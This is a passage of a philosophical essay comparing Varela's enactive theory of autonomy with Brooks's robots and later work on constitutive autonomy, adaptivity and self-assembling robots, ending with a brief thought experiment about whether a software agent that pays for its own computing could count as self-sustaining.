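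Varela, Thompson and Rosch used this distance to argue that enaction follows from the logic of research itself and is not a mere philosophical preference, since an engineer with no stake in their philosophy had arrived at something like it. The argument requires Brooks to have done so independently. However, the transcript of Varela's November 1997 lecture at Brooks's laboratory, *Why a Science of Mind Implies the Transcendence of Nature* (Varela, 1997), records the host telling the audience that Brooks based his technology on Varela's work. If the host was right, the argument fails, because Brooks's robots would be an application of Varela's ideas and not independent support for them. Brooks's own account is more believable than a compliment in an introduction and is consistent with the argument, although a single engineer is limited evidence.

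Brooks's paper for the Paris conference was about evolution, which his robots lacked. In 1990 he had written that his approach would soon have to solve the problem of constructing behaviors automatically. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks (1991) proposed genetic programming, which applies selection, mutation and crossover to whole programs instead of strings of bits. He also outlined a new way of writing behaviors that would suit this method. He thought that evolved programs would have to be ten to a hundred times as complex as any evolved so far before they could compete with handwritten ones.

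Evolution needs many trials. For example, testing 100 programs per generation for 50 generations, at one minute per program, takes 5,000 minutes. A robot with Attila's planned batteries, which would allow half an hour of walking in every five hours, would need almost five weeks to run these tests, even if nothing broke. Simulation is much faster, but Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots were almost certain to fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors interact with the world in ways that are very hard to simulate. Researchers could also waste effort on problems that no physical robot would have. He therefore wanted them to check their results regularly on real machines.

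Brooks did not expect to get a perfect simulation, but he would have accepted one, at least for programming a robot. Varela's objection to simulation went further, since even a perfect one would not have satisfied him.

### The cockroach's next step

Varela returns to the robots in *Patterns of Life*, where he cites Brooks and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels as evidence that situated agents with progressively richer internal modules had become a productive research program, even in a field as pragmatic as robotics. He agrees with Brooks that AI had gone wrong by using abstraction to separate out the problems that can be solved without perception and motor skill. The passage is in his discussion of nervous systems, not of cells. He praises how the robots connect perception and movement but does not claim that they produce themselves.

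In *The Re-Enchantment of the Concrete*, Varela (1995) argues that knowledge is primarily concrete and embodied, and that brains are patchworks of subnetworks put together by a long history of tinkering. Many subprocesses compete in every cognitive act, and he wanted to know how one of them prevails. In his example, a man strolling down the street reaches into his pocket and finds that his wallet is missing. He stops, and a moment later he is hurrying back to the store where he bought cigarettes, hardly noticing the trees and passersby. Varela calls each such readiness to act a microidentity, and the corresponding situation a microworld. An agent switches from one microidentity and microworld to the next in a breakdown, when the current way of acting no longer works.

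Varela then considers a cockroach, which gets around in practically any environment with only a few modes of locomotion: standing, slow walking, fast walking and running. The animal has to select the mode appropriate to a given moment, and Varela says this selection is neither decided from outside nor simply planned ahead. He sees this as the key to autonomy, since a living system finds its way into the next moment out of its own resources. How the mode is selected is, for him, also a central question in designing autonomous robots, and he wonders how far similar solutions would apply to them.

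*The Artificial Life Route to Artificial Intelligence* (Steels and Brooks, 1995) places Varela's chapter at the front, directly before one by Brooks. Brooks's subsumption architecture gives only part of the answer Varela wanted. The situation in the room determines when the robot Allen switches between behaviors, so Allen does not plan the switches ahead. But Brooks himself decided which layers could suppress which others, and the robot could not change that order.

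*Controlling cockroach chaos* (Thomas, 2010) describes a later machine that comes closer, a robotic cockroach from Germany that changes its gait by itself to suit the surface. A small circuit with chaotic dynamics produces its walking rhythm, and sensor signals can stabilize the circuit into one of several regular patterns. The gaits are therefore patterns in the circuit's own activity rather than separate programs, although the builders still determined what counted as a suitable gait.

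### The bet

Varela, Thompson and Rosch, like Brooks, were willing to bet that within "perhaps a few years" such robots would evolve into Creatures intelligent enough for people to start using them. They also reported that Brooks hoped to reach insect-level intelligence within two years, with a Creature of fourteen layers.

Genghis was the laboratory's closest thing to an insect at the time. It weighed 1 kilogram and had six legs, 12 motors and no central model of its own body. Brooks describes its control system as a series of eight additions, from standing up and blind walking to following a person by body heat. In the same paper he lists as an unsolved problem how to combine more than about a dozen behaviors so that they cooperate. So a year before the book repeated his hope for a fourteen-layer Creature, building one was still slightly beyond what he knew how to do.

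Brooks then changed direction. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1994) set out to understand human cognition by building a machine with vision, hearing, speech and hands, which would learn to think from its bodily experiences. This machine became the humanoid robot Cog. At the end of Varela's 1997 lecture, someone asked whether computers could have inner experience. Varela jokingly passed the question to Brooks, who was in the audience, and then said that he did not know, but saw no objection in principle to a descendant of Cog becoming aware, perhaps in the fortieth generation. This is consistent with Varela's rejection of disembodied theories of life, since Cog had a body.

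Brooks's loss of interest in insects was only one reason the two-year hope failed. Szczecinski, Goldsmith and colleagues write in *Insect and Crustacean Robot Lit Review* that engineers who modeled robots on animals often lacked the necessary knowledge of nerves and muscles, computing power, components and manufacturing methods. Whether robots have since reached the level of an insect depends on the measure. A robot that can sort laundry on request does something no ant can, but an ant feeds itself and finds its way home without anyone to maintain it.

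*The Embodied Mind* was right in 1991 that robots of this kind would be useful, but the best-known example took eleven years to arrive, not "a few." In 1990 Brooks had imagined a colony of tiny robots that would live on a television screen, absorb energy from its electron beam and keep the glass clean. In the same year he co-founded iRobot, which released the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The early Roombas spiraled, followed walls and turned away from obstacles without building a map, and millions of people bought them. The Roomba is an imperfect example of enactive AI, however, because it has a set task. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that used a camera to map the home, which suggests that Brooks's principle that the world is its own best model does not always hold for cleaning floors.

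In "The Relationship Between Matter and Life" (2001), Brooks wrote that neither artificial intelligence nor artificial life had produced anything that people would mistake for a living organism for more than a moment. He suggested that the models might have a few wrong parameters, be too simple, or need more computing power. But he also took seriously the possibility that they lacked something fundamental, though not mystical, that nobody had yet imagined. He compared this to simulating falling and colliding objects without including mass. Varela's candidate for the missing ingredient was the process by which an organism constitutes its own identity, but Brooks was thinking of some mathematics that biologists did not yet have.

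Many robots of 2025 and 2026 instead learn their skills from large datasets. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, is a neural network that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into motor commands. Like Allen, a robot of this kind gets from sensing to action without a handwritten symbolic description of the room. But it uses one large network rather than separate layers, and it learns mostly from recorded data before it starts work. Helix, a 2025 controller for humanoid robots from the company Figure, has two levels, with a slow model that interprets the scene and the instruction and a fast one that moves the body. The fast level depends on the slow one for direction, whereas Allen's avoid layer works without any layer above it.

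*The Embodied Mind* contains a standard for judging such machines. It warns that representations return when a network acquires a specific capacity in a definite domain, as NetTalk did when it learned to pronounce written English. It calls for a network and its surroundings to shape each other over a long history that only has to be viable. The new robots have a far wider range than NetTalk, but their builders still train them to succeed at tasks that people set. They are therefore not enactive in the book's sense, and their success counts against its prediction that nobody would build "truly intelligent, cognitive artifacts" without the key notions of the enactive approach. A defender could reply that the robots are not truly intelligent, but would then have to say what robot would refute the prediction.

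Brooks remains skeptical of the data-driven approach, for reasons similar to those he had in 1990. In a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity," he argued that robots will not become dexterous by training on videos of people at work, because the videos contain no record of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robot hands have very few comparable sensors. Engineers can test his claim by adding touch to the training data.

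## Whether such robots are autonomous in Varela's sense

By Varela's definition, Brooks's robots were hardly autonomous. In 1979, according to the glossary *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, Varela contrasted autonomy with allonomy, his word for control from outside. Brooks and his colleagues determined the identity of the robot Allen from outside by deciding which parts it would have, where its body ended and what counted as success. Allen largely steered itself and could cross a room without help, but it did nothing to produce or maintain itself.

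Varela praises Brooks in *Patterns of Life* and does not raise this objection there. His successors raised it against robots in general. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, writes that the AI systems of the time do not constitute their own identity, and that the researcher projects onto them any identity they seem to have.

### Behavioral and constitutive autonomy

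The terms "behavioral autonomy" and "constitutive autonomy" also come from these successors. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, introduced them because researchers in artificial life were using "autonomy" for very different things. In robotics it could mean simply running without a cable, and some usage was loose enough to cover a remotely controlled Mars rover. Other authors required a robot to pursue goals, or to behave reliably when conditions changed. All of these uses concern what a system does, so they can apply even when a designer has fixed what the system is.

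Behavioral autonomy comes in degrees, but Varela wrote in 1979 that a system either is autopoietic or is not. Froese and colleagues mention an alternative from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who counts a system as autonomous to the extent that it contributes to its own persistence. A robot that finds its charger has a little constitutive autonomy on Bickhard's view and none on Varela's. The graded view has the advantage of accommodating the simulated cell of 1974, which makes its own wall but not its own catalyst.

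Froese and colleagues apply a phrase from the 1974 paper, "by constitution non-autonomous," to all the robots of their time and to most if not all artificial agents. Varela himself did not rule out autonomous artificial systems. He wrote in 1979 that if his account of living systems was adequate, people could make such systems "at will," and that whether to do so was an ethical problem.

A year later Froese and Di Paolo used the distinction to judge how far the field had followed the program of the Paris conference. They thought the program had succeeded if its aim was to build agents that act in the world. But they read the 1992 introduction as a call to study constitutive autonomy, on which a small, dedicated group of researchers had made relatively little progress. They concluded that Varela and Bourgine had been slightly too optimistic, mainly because the problem turned out to be harder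 than anyone expected. They did not accuse the field of aimless technical wizardry, since the research on behavior had produced mathematical tools that might also help with constitutive autonomy. The 2008 Artificial Life conference rejected their manuscript as both a paper and an abstract, which is consistent with their finding that only a small group studied constitutive autonomy.

### Why sensing and moving are not enough

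The actions of robots like Allen change what they sense, and what they sense changes their actions. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, accept that an agent needs such a loop to have a point of view of its own, but deny that the loop is sufficient, though an engineer might think it is. A thermostat also has such a loop, because it measures the temperature, switches the heater and measures the result, but the householder is the one who wants the room at 20 degrees.

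Making the loop more complicated does not change whose goal it is. The psychologist Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs affect the robot's behavior, but Froese and Ziemke argue that they mean hunger and thirst only to an observer.

They turn to the philosopher Hans Jonas for the missing element. Jonas compared a target-seeking torpedo with an animal. Both sense and steer, but the torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running, whereas an organism has to keep going to exist. Jonas thought that this gives the organism a concern in existing. A robot is like the torpedo, because it remains the same robot even when its battery is empty and someone has to recharge it.

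Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that this does not strictly prove that meaning depends on a precarious existence, and they ask readers to judge the idea by how coherent it makes the theory. This is the weakest point in the case against robots. Anyone who thinks a goal is just a state that a system reliably brings about will not see why the system must also be able to die, though they must then accept that a thermostat's goal is its own.

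The emphasis on precariousness also goes partly beyond what Varela wrote. His 1979 definition of an autonomous system does not mention danger. He comes closer to the idea in 1997, when he traces an organism's world to breakdowns in its autopoiesis, which range from a change in the concentration of some substance to a rupture of the boundary.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who worked with Froese at the University of Sussex, saw a gap in this account. If a system only has to keep its organization, every event that does not destroy it is equally good. An organism needs finer distinctions, so Di Paolo added a requirement called adaptivity. An adaptive system can register that it is approaching a limit of its viability and act to turn back before reaching it. A bacterium meets this requirement if it responds to a shortage of sugar by swimming elsewhere, but not if it merely tolerates the shortage.

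From these ideas Froese and Ziemke derive two design principles for enactive AI:

- **Identity:** the system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
- **Adaptivity:** the system must actively regulate how it senses and moves, in relation to a limit on its viability.

They call the identity principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI because it seems to rule out both of the usual ways of making a robot. An engineer who designs a robot by hand decides what the robot is, and so does one who evolves it, because a genetic algorithm needs individuals to score before it can select any. To satisfy the principle, the engineer would have to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself and then happens to do something useful.

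The adaptivity principle is easier to meet, because it does not specify where the limit comes from. Bourgine and John Stewart described a robot on a tabletop that counts as cognitive as long as it keeps moving and doesn't fall off the edge. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that it must also stay on one side of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot. The edge is less arbitrary, since a fall could break the robot, but neither limit results from anything the robot does to keep itself in existence.

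Froese and Ziemke sort artificial systems by how they exist and how they interact with their surroundings:

| | Exists whether or not it runs | Exists only by keeping itself going |
|---|---|---|
| **Little interaction** | Expert systems | Bourgine and Stewart's model cell |
| **Senses and moves** | Brooks's robots | Ikegami and Suzuki's moving cell |
| **Regulates how it senses and moves** | Di Paolo's simulated robots | None by 2009 |

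Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki made the moving cell by adding rules to Varela's 1974 model that let the links in the wall shift position and let the wall gain or lose links. The cell drifts at random, but when there is more substrate on one side, it moves in that direction because the wall breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from the substrate. Round cells follow the gradient better than spiky ones. The cell has no separate sensors or motors, and it moves as a by-product of repairing its wall.

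Froese and Ziemke consider this a minimal model of a system with its own goals. That description is generous, because the cell, like its predecessor, depends on a catalyst it does not make. Still, nobody programmed the cell to seek substrate the way an engineer programs a robot to seek its charger.

### Closure in the nervous system

The identity principle applies "at some level of description," so a defender of robot autonomy could argue that the level need not be metabolism. An animal's nervous system, or even a habit, might have a closure of its own, and a robot might have that kind of closure without making its own body.

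The reply has a basis in Varela's work. *Patterns of Life* applies the idea of closure to the loop between an animal's sensing and its movement. When a cat watches a bird, its eye movements change the image on its retinas, and the changed image leads to the next eye movement. Most stimulation results from the animal's own motion in this way, so Varela says that behavior is to an important extent the regulation of perception. Stimuli that arrive regardless of what the animal is doing occur mostly in laboratories.

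Varela says that the cognitive self arises at the level of behavior rather than as a spatially bounded entity like the cell. But he says its coherence is embedded in the organism. He does not say that a nervous system could have an identity without a living body around it.

His successors took that further step, or at least laid the groundwork for it. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defines a behavioral kind of autonomy in which a system keeps its essential variables within viable limits by adjusting its own interaction with its surroundings. He calls this "hierarchically decoupled" from metabolism. In an animal, metabolism builds the neurons and keeps them alive, but the neurons' interactions with one another largely determine which of them fire and when.

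A habit shows how such a closure might work. Someone who takes the same route to work every day strengthens the neural connections that lead them along it, and those connections make them take the same route the next day. The habit therefore helps to produce the conditions for its own continuation, and it fades if they stop taking the route. Froese and Di Paolo report that Barandiaran and his colleague Alvaro Moreno require more than this. They want behavior to sustain the stability of the whole neural web, not just of one structure in it.

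Moreno's group in San Sebastián also made one of the strongest arguments against looking for autonomy in robots. Living systems start from molecules that react with one another on their own, and new combinations of molecules can produce new kinds of activity. A robot consists of inert parts, so its designer must always put in more organization than the robot generates. Froese and Di Paolo accept this argument for metabolism and agree that evolving robots is not the way to make living systems. But they reply that the argument does not rule out other kinds of constitutive autonomy, such as that of a nervous system.

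The two sides disagree about whether a pattern of neural activity can have anything at stake by itself. An animal will probably die if its nervous system loses its organization. When a robot's network loses one pattern of activity, it falls into another, and the motors and battery are unharmed. A defender of neural autonomy can consistently reply that the lost pattern was the identity in question and that its end is the relevant kind of death, but such deaths would then be very common.

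### Robots with swapped sensors

Di Paolo tried to give a robot some of this inner stability. Froese and Ziemke describe his simulated robot, which had to approach a series of lights, each appearing some distance away after the previous one disappeared. A genetic algorithm selected controllers for doing this well and for keeping each neuron's firing rate within set limits. Whenever a neuron went outside its limits, a rule specified by the evolved genes changed the strength of its incoming connections.

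Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, a change the robots had never encountered during their evolution. If a light is on a robot's left, its signal now arrives where signals from the right used to arrive, so the robot turns right, away from the light. At first, every robot that has learned to steer by these signals gets worse at its task.

Some of the robots eventually recovered and approached lights again. Turning away from the light had pushed their neurons' firing rates outside the limits, so their connections kept changing until the rates were back in range. Because evolution had linked those in-range rates to approaching lights, the changes tended to stop only when the robot was approaching lights again. The mechanism also coped with other disruptions the robots had never met. It resembles Ashby's homeostat, and Di Paolo drew on Ashby's work.

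The recovery is impressive because no part of the controller represents the swap or checks whether the robot is reaching the light. But the neurons respond only to their own firing rates, so a controller could bring them all back into range while the robot continued to flee from the light. Froese and Ziemke say that better designs can reduce this problem but never remove it, because the experimenter imposed the limits. Neither the neuron nor the robot dies if a firing rate stays outside them.

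The robots therefore satisfy the adaptivity principle in its weak form but not the identity principle. They still go beyond Allen, whose layers and wiring stayed the same whatever happened to it.

### Two components that depend on each other

Froese and Di Paolo tried to get around the identity problem by changing what evolution selects. They proposed no longer calling the evolved things "agents" and instead treating them as raw material, tuned so that an autonomous system might form among them. As a test case, they reexamined a simulation they had built to study social interaction.

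In the simulation, two components move left or right along an endless line. Each is 40 units wide and has the same three-neuron network and one sensor, which is on only when the centers of the components are less than 20 units apart. The sensor gives no information about the other component's direction or speed. The two components face opposite ways, so a simple rule such as "always go left" would drive them apart.

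A genetic algorithm evolved a population of 40 solutions over 5,000 generations, favoring those in which the components made contact as far as possible from where they had started. To score well, the components had to find each other, settle on a direction and travel together, despite random noise in their sensors and movements.

The evolved components managed this by oscillating. In the case Froese and Di Paolo analyze, a component that loses contact starts to slow down, which brings the two components together again. Contact makes it speed up. If either condition lasted, the component's network would settle into a fixed state and stop oscillating. Neither lasts, because each change in speed soon makes or breaks contact.

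To find out whether the two components formed one system, Froese and Di Paolo recorded the movements of one of them in a successful trial. They then restarted the trial from the same initial conditions, but replaced that component with its recording. After some initial contact, the other, live component and the recording moved past each other and went off in opposite directions. The joint movement therefore needs two components that respond to each other.

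The paper pays too little attention to the role of noise in this result. Without noise, the live component would have received exactly the same signals as before and would presumably have repeated its original path, even when paired with a recording. But the recording could not correct for new random deviations. The test therefore shows that the components continually stabilize each other, which is more specific than showing that they need each other's presence.

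Froese and Di Paolo judged the result by Varela's 1979 definition. The two oscillations depend on each other for their existence, as the definition requires, although the networks that generate them do not. But the processes must also form a unit recognizable in the space where they exist. The model fell short of this because the pair has nothing else on the line to interact with, and where it goes makes no difference to whether it survives as a pair. Froese and Di Paolo suggested adding other objects, so that the pair would have to behave in certain ways to stay together.

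Another difficulty would remain even if the line were richer. The algorithm rewarded contact between the two components, so the experimenters had in effect chosen the pair as the unit before it formed. Calling the pair a "desirable property" instead of an agent changes the description more than the procedure. The 1974 cell is better in this respect because no score rewarded links for forming a ring.

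### Machines that feed, grow and repair themselves

Other engineers have started with the body. EcoBot-II, a robot that Froese and Ziemke discuss, carries microbes that turn unrefined biomass into electricity. Even if such a robot could gather enough biomass to power its own search for more, this would only resemble a metabolism, because without food the robot would stop running but still be a robot. EcoBot-II's developers more modestly called it a symbiosis between robot and microbes.

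Froese and Ziemke point out that one can draw the boundary differently. Foraging would keep the microbes alive, and the microbes would keep the foraging going, so each process would depend on the other and both could fail. If anything here were constitutively autonomous, it would be this loop of activity rather than the machine in which it takes place.

A more recent project, *Robot Metabolism* (2024), deals with the machine itself. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots from identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 grams, extends from 28 to 43 centimeters, and has a magnet at each end that attaches to other bars at almost any angle. They define robot metabolism by two conditions. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

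In the main experiment, six separate bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape and then folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a 10-degree slope. In another experiment, a robot replaced a bar that had "died." It latched onto a loose bar, dropped the dead one, toppled over twice to get into position and lifted the replacement into place.

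However, a person at a keyboard controlled the bars in all the physical experiments, partly by starting prepared sequences of movements. Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat six-bar shape appeared in 44.3 percent of them, but the tetrahedron never appeared. The researchers still conclude that bars acting at random could "grow" on their own, given more time. That is possible, but their evidence is mostly that a human operator succeeded after dozens of attempts and several changes to the course.

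These robots therefore have less behavioral autonomy than Allen had in the 1980s. A better controller could fix that, and Wyder and colleagues plan to develop one. But it would not bring the robots much closer to Varela's idea of self-production, because they assemble themselves, under guidance, by taking in finished bars that they cannot make, each with its own motors, battery and circuit board. Varela's simulated cell at least turns substrate into links.

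One detail of the design comes closer to what Jonas had in mind. Each bar is programmed to contract, pull in its magnets and let go when its battery runs low. A robot whose bars all ran down would therefore fall apart, whereas Allen would have stood still. But the robot cannot yet recharge its bars, so although it can lose its identity, it can do little to keep it. The designers also chose to make the bars let go and could reverse that choice with a few lines of code.

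The same standard can be applied to software-only AI agents. An agent based on a language model has considerable behavioral autonomy, since it can choose its own intermediate steps and work for long periods without supervision. But the model is a file that remains the same whether or not anyone runs it, like Jonas's torpedo at rest. A harder case would be an agent that had to earn the money for its own computing, and whose owners would shut it down if it failed. Its work would then keep it running, which would let it keep working, much as foraging and digestion would sustain each other in the EcoBot. A shutdown would end this activity, although the file would survive. An enactivist could still object that the agent's existence is precarious only because of its owners' rule, which they could drop without changing anything in the agent.
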